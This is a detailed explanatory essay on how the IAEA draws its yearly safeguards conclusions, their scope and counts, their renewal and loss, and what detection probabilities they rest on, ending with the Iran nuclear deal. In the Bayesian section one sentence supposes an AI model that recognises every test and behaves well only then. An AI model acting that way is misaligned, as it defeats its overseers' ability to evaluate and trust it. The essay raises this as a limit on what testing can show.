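From the late 1980s the agency planned its inspections using a fixed list of activities for each type of facility. This made it easy to show that countries were treated equally, but it also encouraged inspectors to complete the list whether or not it was the best way to detect anything in a particular country. The agency gradually moved towards planning for each country as a whole, which it has called the "State-level concept" since 2004.

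This became a serious dispute in 2012, when the agency's member states asked the Secretariat to explain the concept. Some governments feared that evaluators would make subjective judgments about which countries deserved suspicion, or that rivals could steer inspections by supplying intelligence. The Secretariat's first report, in August 2013, raised more questions than it answered. The Secretariat then collected 18 written responses, held six technical meetings and produced its much longer supplementary document in August 2014.

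Its main answer was a closed list of six factors that could affect how it plans and evaluates its work in a country:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the agency has drawn;
- the country's nuclear industry and related technical capabilities;
- the technical quality of its national or regional system for accounting for nuclear material;
- the agency's ability to use particular measures there, such as remote cameras;
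- cooperation between the country and the agency, including prompt reports, access and visas;
- the agency's past experience there, from unresolved anomalies to power cuts that affect equipment.

The Secretariat said that these factors exclude political considerations and that every group follows the same procedures. It cited the internal reviews as a safeguard against bias. It also promised that tailored plans would create no new obligations and that it would check third-party information before acting on it.

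This answers part of the complaint. A government can see most of the facts behind the first four factors for itself, and the agency discusses the relevant parts of an inspection plan with it. The standard processing times introduced since then leave less to the opinion of each evaluation group. Refusing outside intelligence would be a poor remedy, since before 1991 the agency lacked the information it needed to find Iraq's undeclared sites.

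The last two factors are more open to interpretation. Late visas are documented, but no public rule sets how much they should count against a country. More importantly, the six factors mainly govern where and how hard inspectors look. They set no standard for how strong an explanation must be before evaluators accept it, which was the central question in South Korea.

Evaluation reports are confidential, so a government that suspects discrimination cannot compare its own file with another country's. Internal reviewers can compare files, but they work for the same department as the evaluators. The IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) says that internal peer review was expanded, and the agency said in 2025 that its revised planning procedure had given reproducible results. Outsiders cannot check either claim. Publishing the reports would expose commercial secrets and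 sources, and would show a cheating government what inspectors had missed. But the agency could give the same anonymised file to two evaluation groups, let outside experts observe, and publish how often the groups agreed. The Secretariat has good evidence that its evaluators follow a common procedure, but without a test like this, there is much weaker public evidence that different evaluators would reach the same conclusion.

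A newer version of the worry is that software makes the judgment. In October 2025 the director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the idea that the agency blindly follows an AI platform and said its inspectors draw the conclusions. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an AI-generated summary of the meeting, reports that he described AI as a way to filter and order information. This fits the agency's own account from that year, in which machine learning helps collect open-source documents, a chatbot assists with administration, and image-recognition software speeds up the review of camera footage at seven Canadian facilities. Human analysts check the collected documents for relevance, which removes false leads but does not recover useful ones the software missed.

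## The grades of finding, their yearly renewal and their loss

The broader conclusion is the widest of several findings that the Secretariat can report about a country. A country may receive a narrower one because it has signed fewer agreements or because the agency has not finished its evaluation. The table condenses the standard wordings in the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*.

| Agreements in force | What the agency found no indication of | What it concludes |
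|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared places; undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared places | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
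| Comprehensive safeguards agreement only | Diversion of declared material; undeclared production or processing at declared places | Declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Agreement on particular items (India, Israel, Pakistan) | Diversion of the material, or misuse of the facilities and other items, under safeguards | The material, facilities and items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
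| Voluntary offer (the five nuclear-weapon states) | Undeclared withdrawal of material from safeguards | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as its agreement allows |
| No safeguards agreement | – | No conclusion |

The IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) mentions the check for undeclared production at declared places, which the statement for 2019 did not. The check covers cases such as South Korea's plutonium experiment, in which scientists secretly irradiated uranium in a declared reactor.

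The yearly findings vary only in scope. The Secretariat states the narrower ones as flatly as the broader conclusion, and it never reports that a country's material is probably peaceful or that it is surer of one country than of another. It does express likelihood elsewhere. For years it has said that a building destroyed in Syria in 2007 was "very likely" an undeclared reactor.

India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and most experts think Israel has them too, yet all three receive a favourable finding every year because it covers only the items they have placed under safeguards. The finding for the nuclear-weapon states also allows for withdrawals from safeguards. For 2019 the IAEA reported that there had been none in France, Russia, Britain or the United States, but it did not list China.

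Scope can also vary within one country. For 2023 the broader conclusion covered New Zealand but not the Cook Islands or Niue, which come under New Zealand's comprehensive safeguards agreement but not its Protocol. It covered the European part of the Netherlands but not the Caribbean islands.

A finding limited to declared material does not settle whether a country also has undeclared material. Even in a country without a Protocol, the agency looks for signs of undeclared work and would report them in its statement. But it says that without the Protocol's measures it cannot give "credible assurance" that such work is absent. The finding for Brazil, for example, offers little reassurance that the country has no hidden material, though it is no reason to suspect any.

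### The counts

The IAEA published its safeguards statement for 2025 in June 2026. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority tabulated the results in *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), and they can be compared with the IAEA's own figures for 2019 and 2024.

| Finding | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All material peaceful | 69 | 75 | 75 |
| Declared material peaceful, Protocol in force, evaluation continuing | 62 | 61 | 63 |
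| Declared material peaceful, no Protocol | 44 | 31 | 32 |
| Declared material peaceful at some facilities, no conclusion at others | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Particular items peaceful | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Material in selected facilities peaceful or properly withdrawn | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| No conclusion because of an old small quantities protocol | 0 | 15 | 11 |
| **States where the agency applied safeguards** | **183** | **190** | **190** |
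| No conclusion because the NPT member has no safeguards agreement in force | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The counts leave out Taiwan, which receives the broader conclusion but which the agency does not list as a state. They also leave out North Korea, where the agency has done no verification since April 2009 and so draws no conclusion. The only split finding for 2025 is Iran's, because the agency could not verify material at sites hit by military attacks that June.

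Over six years, the number of states with the broader conclusion rose by only six, while the number with both agreements in force rose by seven, from 131 to 138, so the backlog of unfinished evaluations has hardly changed.

The 63 states with unfinished evaluations are a mixed group. The equivalent list for 2023 included Saint Kitts and Nevis, Mexico, Serbia and Iraq. It also included Morocco, which was a year away from its first broader conclusion, and Libya and Ukraine, which had lost theirs. The agency publicly described all of them in the same way, saying that evaluation "remained ongoing". A reader cannot tell from that wording whether the agency is waiting for paperwork, pursuing a difficult question or unable to reach a site.

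### Why some small states no longer receive a finding

Until recently, states received the same declared-material finding despite a larger difference in how much the agency could check. Many countries with little or no nuclear material have a small quantities protocol, an addition to the comprehensive safeguards agreement that suspends most of the agreement's procedures. The agency introduced the standard text in 1974 to spare such countries pointless paperwork. Under that text, a state need not send an initial report listing all its nuclear material, and the agency cannot carry out the inspections that would verify one. The agency therefore has almost no way to check that a state still has little enough material to qualify.

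In 2005 the Board called this a weakness in the system and approved a revised text. It restores the initial report and the right to inspect. A state that has or plans a nuclear facility cannot use it. But each state had to agree to the change, and some did not. The agency kept drawing the declared-material finding for those states for another eighteen years.

Saudi Arabia had the old text until 2024. For 2019 the agency reported its conclusions for Saudi Arabia and Brazil in identical words, although its inspectors regularly check Brazil's nuclear plants and had no comparable rights in Saudi Arabia.

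In its statement for 2023 the Secretariat said that the old text significantly affected its ability to draw a credible conclusion, and that it would no longer draw one for the states concerned, given how long they had had to act. For 2024 it therefore reported no conclusion for 15 states. One of them had an Additional Protocol in force, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, so even the Protocol did not make up for the missing reports and inspections. The agency stopped reporting conclusions for the 15 because the evidence had always been too thin to support them, not because it had discovered anything.

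Withholding the finding may also have put useful pressure on governments. The IAEA reported that during 2024 Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone adopted the revised text, and Bolivia and Saudi Arabia gave up their small quantities protocols. By the statement for 2025, only 11 states were without a finding for this reason. The effect is hard to separate from that of the agency's long campaign of visits and letters, since four states had amended their protocols in 2019, before the agency threatened to withhold the finding.

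### A finding about one past year

Each finding covers a single calendar year that has already ended. The agency means the word "remained" in the formula literally and makes no forecast. If a government started a secret programme in January 2026, the statement published that June would not cover it, because it would be about 2025. The first statement to cover the programme would be due around June 2027, about seventeen months after the work began.

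The Secretariat draws the conclusion afresh each year without restarting its investigation. Evaluation is continuous, and old declarations, samples and satellite images stay on file. Mistakes can also persist. If a country had hidden some plutonium in 2010 and still had it, every later statement that all its nuclear material was in peaceful use would be wrong. Annual renewal gives the agency another chance to notice such an error if it has received new information or re-examines the old evidence.

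The IAEA has no special procedure for withdrawing the broader conclusion. If the Secretariat lacks the basis for it in a given year, it reports a narrower finding. This is an advantage of the yearly cycle. To revoke a permanent conclusion, the agency would have to make a case against a country, and member governments would probably contest that case. Because the conclusion expires by default, the agency has to justify drawing it again.

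Governments value an unbroken record of receiving the broader conclusion. Japan's regulator notes that the country has received it for every year since 2003, and Rasheed reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the United Arab Emirates has now received it for a fourth year.

Records like these suggest that renewal may be a formality, and the published lists allow a rough test. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 70 states for 2018 and renewed it for all of them except Libya for 2019. Of the remaining 69, all but Ukraine also appear on the list for 2023, along with six newcomers: El Salvador, Lesotho, Nicaragua, Nigeria, Paraguay and the United Arab Emirates. The totals for 2024 and 2025 leave little room for further losses. Between 2019 and 2025 the Secretariat made roughly 500 renewal decisions, and only two states are known to have lost the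 conclusion. This comparison would miss any state that lost the conclusion and regained it between 2019 and 2023.

A renewal rate above 99 per cent would be expected if evaluators rarely reconsidered their earlier judgement, or if nearly all these countries were honest. The second explanation is plausible, since each country had passed an evaluation that often takes years. The rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, so the details of the two losses matter more.

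### Libya and Ukraine

In the summary of its report for 2019, the Secretariat wrote that it was "unable to draw" the broader conclusion for one state that had previously received it. It did not name the state there, but the country lists show it was Libya, now listed among the states still under evaluation. Libya had given up a secret weapons programme in 2003, so the agency had more reason than usual to want current information. Rival forces fought over Tripoli for much of 2019, so a lack of safe access is a plausible explanation. The agency still concluded that Libya's declared material had remained in peaceful use, which suggests that it lacked information and had not found a violation.

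Libya probably lost integrated safeguards, a lighter inspection plan, when it lost the broader conclusion in 2019. The number of countries with integrated safeguards stayed at 67 that year even though one country joined, so another must have left. Libya was still in the lower group for 2023.

The reasons are clearer for Ukraine. It had the broader conclusion and integrated safeguards for 2019, but neither for 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion. The agency again did not draw the conclusion for 2025. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026), conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some of the material Ukraine had declared. The EU praised Ukraine's cooperation and noted that the agency had found nothing to suggest a proliferation concern. Australia's statement, *Agenda item 5(c):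 The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026), called on Russia to return control of all Ukrainian nuclear facilities.

Ukraine's case is good evidence that the agency does not renew the conclusion as a courtesy. Renewal would have been easier politically, because many governments on the Board sympathise with Ukraine and the agency had reported no sign that the country was hiding anything. The agency withheld the conclusion because inspectors could not do enough of their work. An innocent country can therefore lose its finding because of what another country's army does, and the public wording does not distinguish it from a country that has been slow to answer questions.

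It is less clear why Ukraine kept the narrower finding. If inspectors could not verify some declared material, one might expect Ukraine to lose the conclusion about declared material first. For Iran, the Secretariat drew no conclusion about the declared material it could not verify. Iran's unverified stock includes highly enriched uranium, and Iran was refusing to cooperate while Ukraine was helping, which could explain the different treatment. The agency may also have had enough other information about the Ukrainian material, or the amount may have been too small to matter. Neither the EU nor Australia gave the reason in its statement.

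Both losses occurred in countries at war, and neither is known to have followed the discovery of a secret programme. They show that the agency will withhold the broader conclusion when it cannot do its work, but not whether it would notice if a peaceful, cooperative country began to cheat after receiving the conclusion.

### Fewer inspections after a favourable finding

That question matters more because the broader conclusion changes how the agency inspects a country. Once practical arrangements are in place, the country moves to integrated safeguards, in which the agency combines its powers under both agreements and usually inspects declared sites less. This move can take time. Of the 74 states with the broader conclusion for 2023, 70 had integrated safeguards during the year. The other four were Lesotho, Nicaragua, Paraguay and the United Arab Emirates. For 2024 the figure was 71 of 75.

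Many routes to a weapon need both declared material and a secret plant. A government that removes spent fuel from a power reactor, for example, cannot use the plutonium in a weapon until it has a plant to extract it. If the IAEA is confident that the country has no hidden reprocessing plant, detecting a removal of spent fuel is less urgent, and inspectors can check the fuel less often. In its report for 2019, the Secretariat said that it could reduce the intensity of inspections for this reason. By 2023 its wording had changed, and it said that it "optimized" their frequency and intensity.

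One mistake can weaken two checks. Suppose the agency wrongly concludes that a country has no secret reprocessing plant. It then inspects the spent fuel less often, which makes it easier for the government to divert spent fuel to the plant that the agency missed. The next year, the Secretariat will have fewer inspection results to evaluate, and it may take the lack of new anomalies as support for its earlier conclusion.

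Several things limit the danger. Routine inspections of declared material were never the main way to find secret plants, as Iraq showed, and the measures meant to find them, such as visits under the Protocol and analysis at headquarters, continue under integrated safeguards. Many of the countries concerned also have few inspections to cut. The Holy See and Monaco, for example, have the broader conclusion but no nuclear industry. The worry applies mainly to countries with large nuclear industries, such as Japan, Germany, Canada and South Korea.

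In those countries, inspections at declared sites can still provide evidence of hidden work, as they did in South Korea and North Korea. If integrated safeguards lead to fewer visits to these sites, the agency could miss evidence it cannot get from satellite images or trade records.

The agency has released only partial information about the size of the reductions. By mid-2025 it had used its newer planning method for 45 states with the broader conclusion. The IAEA reported that the expected yearly number of field verification activities stayed the same or fell for almost all of them, and that a few needed a limited increase. The increases are reassuring because they show that the method can lead to more inspection as well as less. But the agency said that the changes had to fit within existing resources, so its planners had a financial reason to look for savings. A count of visits also does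 not measure how likely inspectors are to detect anything. One well-timed random inspection may deter cheating better than several that the operator can predict, and the agency says it relies increasingly on improved random scheduling and on technology.

Each year the agency could choose a few facilities at random, inspect them at the old intensity and compare the results to learn more about what the lighter inspections miss. If the heavier inspections regularly found problems that the lighter ones had missed, the agency would have reason to restore some of the heavier ones. Finding nothing new would be weaker evidence, because violations are rare and the sample would be small.

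### Unable to conclude, an open question, or a breach

When the agency does not renew a finding, it is not accusing the country of a violation. News reports often confuse three outcomes that have different causes and come from different bodies.

Sometimes the Secretariat lacks the evidence to draw a particular conclusion. It could not draw the broader conclusion for Ukraine because of the war, and it could not draw a conclusion for states that kept the old text of the small quantities protocol because their agreements were outdated. It has also been unable to draw one for North Korea every year since inspectors left, because the government will not let them in. Only a refusal reflects badly on the government, and the wording of the finding does not always show the reason.

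The Secretariat may also have an open question about something specific that a government has not explained, such as uranium particles found at a place the state never declared. The agency can close such a question without accepting that the state was innocent. In 2023 Iran provided information about particles at one of three undeclared locations, and the agency said it no longer regarded the matter as outstanding "at this stage". It added that its assessment of the undeclared nuclear work there had not changed.

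The Board of Governors makes findings of non-compliance, often by a vote, and a finding can lead to a report to the UN Security Council. The Secretariat supplies the facts, but governments decide whether those facts amount to a breach. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) notes that the Board's June 2025 finding against Iran was the first in nearly two decades. The Board based it on years of poor cooperation over undeclared locations. The Board recalled that breach in a June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026), which passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. It separately noted that the Secretariat could not draw a conclusion about Iran's previously declared material, a problem that arose after the breach.

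These outcomes can occur in almost any combination. In June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance over the suspected reactor. Eight years later Syria had still not answered the agency's questions about it. Yet the Secretariat concluded for 2019 that Syria's declared material had remained in peaceful activities, because inspectors had been able to check the small research reactor and the other location that Syria had declared. Both findings could be true because Syria had never declared the suspected reactor. The questions stayed open until a new government began to cooperate, and Radio Farda's *آژانس بین‌المللی انرژی اتمی* describes a later IAEA report on how they were resolved. South Korea, by contrast, admitted enriching uranium in secret, but the Board made no finding of non-compliance, and the country received the broader conclusion three years later.

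## How much confidence the finding carries

The Secretariat bases its conclusions about declared and undeclared material on different kinds of evidence. It can calculate how likely its inspectors are to notice that a government has taken plutonium from a declared store, but it publishes no comparable figure for detecting a secret plant.

### Numbers for declared material

The IAEA's goals for declared material specify a significant quantity, a time limit and a probability of detection. In its safeguards glossary (2022), the agency also estimates how quickly a state could turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming the state already has every plant it needs and has practised with substitute materials.

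| Declared material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts | Time limit for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, in pure compounds such as oxide | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside spent fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

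The IAEA sets the probability of detection at 90, 50 or 20 per cent, depending on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection. The probability depends on how many items inspectors check. For example, if a store holds 100 sealed containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a government that wants 8 kg has to empty four of them. Inspectors open containers at random and can tell at once if one is empty. If they open six, they have a 22 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. They need to open 16 for a 51 per cent chance and 44 for a 91 per cent chance.

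Real inspections are harder because a government could take a little from many containers and measurements contain errors, but analysts can model both complications. *Stochastic Approaches for Calculating and Aggregating Detection Probabilities for Nuclear Material Diversion*, a paper with a contributor from the IAEA, describes a simulation that estimates the detection probability inspectors actually achieved. The simulation uses the number of items in a store, the measurements taken and the instruments' known errors, and it covers removals of up to two significant quantities.

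Critics dispute the amounts and times used in these calculations. Thomas Cochran's chapter for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, includes an estimate that a 20-kiloton bomb needs between 3 and 6 kg of plutonium, depending on the builder's skill. If 4 kg is enough, the government in the example has to empty only two containers, and inspectors who open 44 will catch it 69 per cent of the time instead of 91. According to the agency's glossary, the significant quantity allows for manufacturing losses. The time limits are open to a similar objection, because a state that had prepared everything else could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts within ten days of an inspection, almost three weeks before the next one was due.

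The time limits also mean that assurance about declared material weakens over time. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2026) wrote that the longer it cannot verify the country's declared stocks, the greater the risk that it cannot give assurance about them. Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, according to PBS. By mid-2026, they had not seen Iran's for nearly a year.

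### Effort without a probability

For undeclared activity, the IAEA's 2014 document sets the level of work only "in more general terms", leaves the details to each year's plan, and gives no probability of detection.

The agency's newer planning method also sets performance targets for secret steps, but a target need not be a probability. In *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, Arno (2022) expected the agency to define its targets for these steps by how often it would carry out particular analyses at headquarters and, where possible, visits. The IAEA's account of the finished method lists the same kinds of work for secret steps and attaches no probability to them.

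The frequency of a search measures effort, not the chance of detection. Monthly searches of trade records for centrifuge parts may be very likely or very unlikely to expose a secret enrichment plant, depending on whether its builders bought anything abroad.

Many routes include at least one secret step, and the agency has no probability of detecting such steps, so it cannot calculate its chance of detecting a government somewhere along those routes. The calculation needs a figure for every step. For example, if inspectors had an independent 30 per cent chance of detecting each of three steps, a government would complete all three unnoticed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34, and the inspectors would have a 66 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

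In a 2014 IAEA symposium paper, *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, Listner, Canty and colleagues explain why the figures are missing. Inspectors can sample from a list of the 100 containers in the store, but they have no list of the places in a country where a secret plant might be. Signs of an illegal import could turn up anywhere in the world, and analysts do not know in advance which clue will matter.

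In a 2014 document, the IAEA told governments that it aims for "credible assurance" because "it is not possible to provide absolute assurance". Its glossary repeats the distinction. Neither document specifies how small the chance of a hidden programme must be for assurance to count as credible, so "credible" describes a professional standard and cannot be converted into a level of confidence.

### What the finding leaves out

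Even a perfectly reliable broader conclusion would not cover a country's future actions or its government's intentions. A country with tonnes of plutonium oxide in a declared store can receive the conclusion, although the agency estimates that it might need only one to three weeks to make weapon parts.

A state would need to have prepared the rest of the weapon first, and much of that work uses no nuclear material. If the IAEA receives credible signs of such work, it follows them up and informs its Board. But the broader conclusion does not certify that there is no weapons work.

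A comprehensive safeguards agreement also allows a state to take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military purpose other than explosives, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. The state must promise not to use the material for weapons during that time and must agree on an arrangement with the agency, which reports the arrangement to the Board. The normal checks do not apply to the material while it is in that use.

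### What "no indication" is worth

A finding of "no indication" is more reassuring if the Secretariat was likely to find signs of a hidden programme had one existed. We can calculate how much more using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The example below uses invented numbers, and the IAEA does not use this method.

Suppose a country has a 5 per cent chance of running a hidden programme, and the agency has a 30 per cent chance each year of detecting one if it exists. Assume also that the programme runs the whole time and that an honest country always gets a clean result.

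A hidden programme escapes detection in any one year with probability 0.7. The probability that it escapes for five years is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168.

The country could produce five clean years in two ways. It could have a programme that the agency missed every time, or it could be honest:

hidden programme and five clean years = 0.05 × 0.168 = 0.0084

no programme and five clean years = 0.95 × 1 = 0.95.

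The chance of a hidden programme, given five clean years, is the first figure as a share of the total:

0.0084 ÷ (0.0084 + 0.95) = 0.0088, or about 0.9 per cent.

After five clean years, the chance has therefore fallen from 5 per cent to 0.9 per cent, and after another five it would fall to 0.15 per cent. On these assumptions, the agency could reach any level of confidence by waiting.

The weak assumption is that every hidden programme runs the same 30 per cent risk every year. Some programmes might leave no trace that any current method would pick up, for instance because they are small, use only home-made equipment and employ people who never talk. Call the share of such programmes the undetectable fraction, and suppose that it is 20 per cent. The other 80 per cent still run the 30 per cent risk. A hidden programme now escapes for five years with probability

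0.2 + (0.8 × 0.168) = 0.334,

and the chance that the country has one after five clean years is

(0.05 × 0.334) ÷ (0.05 × 0.334 + 0.95) = 0.017, or 1.7 per cent.

| Clean years | Chance of a hidden programme if all are detectable | Chance if 20 per cent are undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 0.15% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.004% | 1.0% |
| Any number | Approaches 0 | Never below 1.0% |

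The floor in the last column comes from the programmes that can never be found:

(0.05 × 0.2) ÷ (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) = 0.0104.

Repeating the same checks gradually rules out the programmes that those checks could find, but not the others. In this example, the odds of a hidden programme start at 1 to 19. If the checks cannot detect one fifth of possible hidden programmes, clean results can reduce those odds at most fivefold, to 1 to 95, however many years they continue. The same limit would apply to repeated tests of an AI model that could recognise every test and behave well in it.

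More effort therefore helps more at first, but a new method can help more over time. If the agency doubled its yearly chance of detection to 60 per cent, the chance of a hidden programme would be 1.1 per cent after five clean years and 1.0 per cent after ten. If it instead found a new method that halved the share of programmes it cannot detect to 10 per cent, the chance would be 1.3 per cent after five clean years and 0.7 per cent after ten. Swipe sampling was a new method of this kind, because it could reveal experiments that ordinary accounting could not.

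The 20 per cent is invented, and nobody knows the true figure, but it could be high for two reasons. First, experts in Pilat, Budlong Sylvester and Stanbro (2002), *Expert Elicitation and the Problem of Detecting Undeclared Activities*, questioned whether the chance of detection builds up over time. They thought that a programme which had gone unnoticed for a while would probably stay unnoticed unless the traces it left changed or its security slipped. Second, governments choose how to cheat. Good inspections may deter a government that would have used an easily detected route, which lowers the initial 5 per cent. But the governments that cheat anyway will tend to be those that have found a route inspectors watch poorly, so the undetectable fraction may be larger among actual programmes than among all conceivable ones.

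The starting figure matters just as much. Five per cent is far too high for Monaco. If a country starts at 20 per cent, five clean years lower that to 7.7 per cent, assuming the same undetectable fraction. An outsider could therefore reasonably trust one country much more than another, even after identical inspections and findings.

### Attempts to estimate detection

Researchers have tried for decades to supply the missing probability. One attempt, by Canty and Avenhaus (1994), is titled *Detection of undeclared activity: Quantifying the unquantifiable*.

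Pilat and colleagues at the Los Alamos National Laboratory asked experts instead. Between September 2000 and April 2002, they ran three exercises covering 16 steps that a secret programme might take. Experts judged how likely each sign of the work was to appear in the agency's information, whether analysts would recognise it, and whether the government could hide it. The experts wrote their answers separately, explained their differences and then met to settle them. They agreed on nearly all the probabilities, but the paper does not print them.

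Some of the experts' reasoning is more useful than a single number would be. They thought that a country able to make its own equipment would be harder to catch, because it would place fewer suspicious orders abroad. They thought that democracies could keep secret programmes too, especially when the work had broad political support. A tip from another government could be decisive, but the IAEA could not count on getting one. The experts also questioned the exercise's assumption that the agency's follow-up would be fully effective once it noticed something odd. South Korea's slow admission of its plutonium experiment suggests that their doubts were justified.

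Listner and colleagues compare four ways to get a figure:

- By analogy, analysts could assume that a full set of measures misses 10 per cent of secret plants, the same share as at declared sites. Half the measures would then detect 45 per cent. This is easy to calculate, but almost impossible to validate.
- With Bayes' rule, they could combine the probabilities of particular clues, much as in the illustration above but in more detail. They would still need a starting probability that the state is cheating.
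- They could count past cases and divide the number of missed programmes by the total. There have been few known violations.
- They could estimate errors at each stage of the agency's work, from planning and collecting information to passing on the results. If each of five stages independently lost 10 per cent of the real cases, the agency would miss 41 per cent overall.

The last of these seems the most practical, because the agency could test some of the stages. For example, it could plant invented clues in a file and count how many its analysts found. This would measure how well analysts use the information they have, but not how often a secret programme produces no information at all.

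Past cases provide limited evidence of how reliable the finding is. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of the system that combines comprehensive agreements with Additional Protocols. But Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems. If there had been three attempts, a system with only a 60 per cent chance of catching each one would still have caught all three about one time in five. The record of failures also omits any programme that remains undiscovered.

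Renda, Cojazzi and Kim (2016) used search theory to consider how much searching is enough. Mathematicians first developed the theory for naval warfare, and it was later applied to rescue operations. A planner looking for a lost ship divides the sea into squares, estimates how likely the ship is to be in each, and sends aircraft where an extra hour is most likely to find it. Their paper, *How Much is Enough*, compares existing ways of planning nuclear inspections with this approach but proposes no formal model. The IAEA (2018) listed the ability to determine detection probabilities among the top priorities of its research plan.

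### The dispute over what the finding means

The main complaint is that the broader conclusion overstates what inspectors know. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, written for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Edwin Lyman points out that the IAEA's own director of safeguards had conceded that the agency could not be sure of discovering all undeclared activities at secret sites, even with the Protocol's extra powers. That concession is hard to reconcile with a flat statement that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities, unless readers know that the agency promises only credible assurance.

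Roberts makes a related criticism of the numerical goals in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*. In the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear work, the agency appeared to formally meet its time limits while the governments continued the work. This is a strong objection to using those goals to measure the whole system, but a weaker one to the broader conclusion, which rests on much more than the inspection of declared stores.

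Defenders regard the conclusion as a professional judgement. Governments cannot wait for certainty before deciding whether to sell a country reactor fuel or treat it as a threat. In a Belfer Center paper, John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, describes safeguards as a technical system with political objectives. An auditor who signs a company's accounts does not give a probability of fraud either, and investors still find the signature useful. The agency can also point to some results. In 2014 it told governments that by evaluating all its information about a state together, it had in a number of cases detected material and activities the state should have declared.

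This defence is sound but limited, because a judgement without a number depends heavily on trust in the people who make it. Alvira warns that misrepresenting the agency's work, which she accuses Iran of doing, damages its standing as an objective verifier. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards*, from a joint project by American and Russian experts, reports that disagreement between their two governments has weakened the habits of cooperation that let the agency work as an independent technical authority. Rockwood and colleagues recommend more openness and consultation, and want governments as well as the Secretariat to rebut baseless challenges to the agency's authority. Outsiders still could not learn from any of this how often evaluators miss something.

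There are reasonable arguments against publishing a probability. A figure based on expert guesses could look as reliable as one based on counting containers. Publishing separate figures for each route would also show governments which route the agency was least likely to detect. And to publish the chance that a particular country has a hidden programme, the agency would need a starting probability for that country. Listner and colleagues note that equal treatment would require the same starting figure for every state, which would be unrealistic. Different figures would require the agency to judge how likely each government is to cheat, which it has always refused to do.

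But these arguments apply less to the probability of detecting a programme if one exists, because estimating it requires no opinion about whether one does. In the last of their three exercises, Pilat and colleagues asked experts about three types of imaginary country and got broadly similar probabilities for all of them. The agency could therefore publish a rough range for a typical country, combined across all routes, without accusing any country or revealing which route is hardest to detect. The range might be very wide, but governments could still combine it with their own estimate of how likely a programme is, and they would know how much weight to give a year in which inspectors found nothing.

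## The Iran nuclear deal: a finding that could end restrictions early

The broader conclusion brings most countries a good reputation and somewhat lighter inspections, but for Iran it would also have ended sanctions. In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal, with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain and the United States. The European Union also took part. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the others promised to lift sanctions in stages. The negotiators set a date for each stage, but the broader conclusion could bring several of those dates forward.

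### Whichever came first

The deal took effect on 18 October 2015, known as Adoption Day, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Its text, annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), defines a later milestone called Transition Day. This would come eight years after Adoption Day or when the IAEA's director general reported that the agency had reached the broader conclusion, "whichever is earlier". The Security Council used the same formula for most of its own restrictions. A blog post, *Broader Conclusion that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities*, counts fourteen uses of the term "broader conclusion" in the resolution and the deal.

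| Measure | Latest end date | Could the finding end it sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| UN limits on major arms sales to Iran and on arms exports from it; UN travel bans | October 2020 | Yes |
| UN limits on ballistic-missile work and trade; UN asset freezes | October 2023 | Yes |
| EU proliferation sanctions; US sanctions on Iran's purchases of nuclear goods and services | October 2023 | Yes |
| Security Council approval of nuclear-related sales to Iran | October 2025 | Yes |
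| Resolution 2231 itself | October 2025 | No |
| Enrichment to at most 3.67 per cent, and only at the Natanz plant; a small stock of enriched uranium; no reprocessing | January 2031 | No |
| IAEA monitoring of centrifuge parts | January 2036 | No |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | January 2041 | No |

The finding could end a restriction early, but the restriction would end on its scheduled date even if the agency had not reached the finding. Neither the IAEA's Board nor the Security Council had to vote on it. The Council asked the director general to report the conclusion "as soon as" the agency reached it, and that report alone would have been enough to end the restriction.

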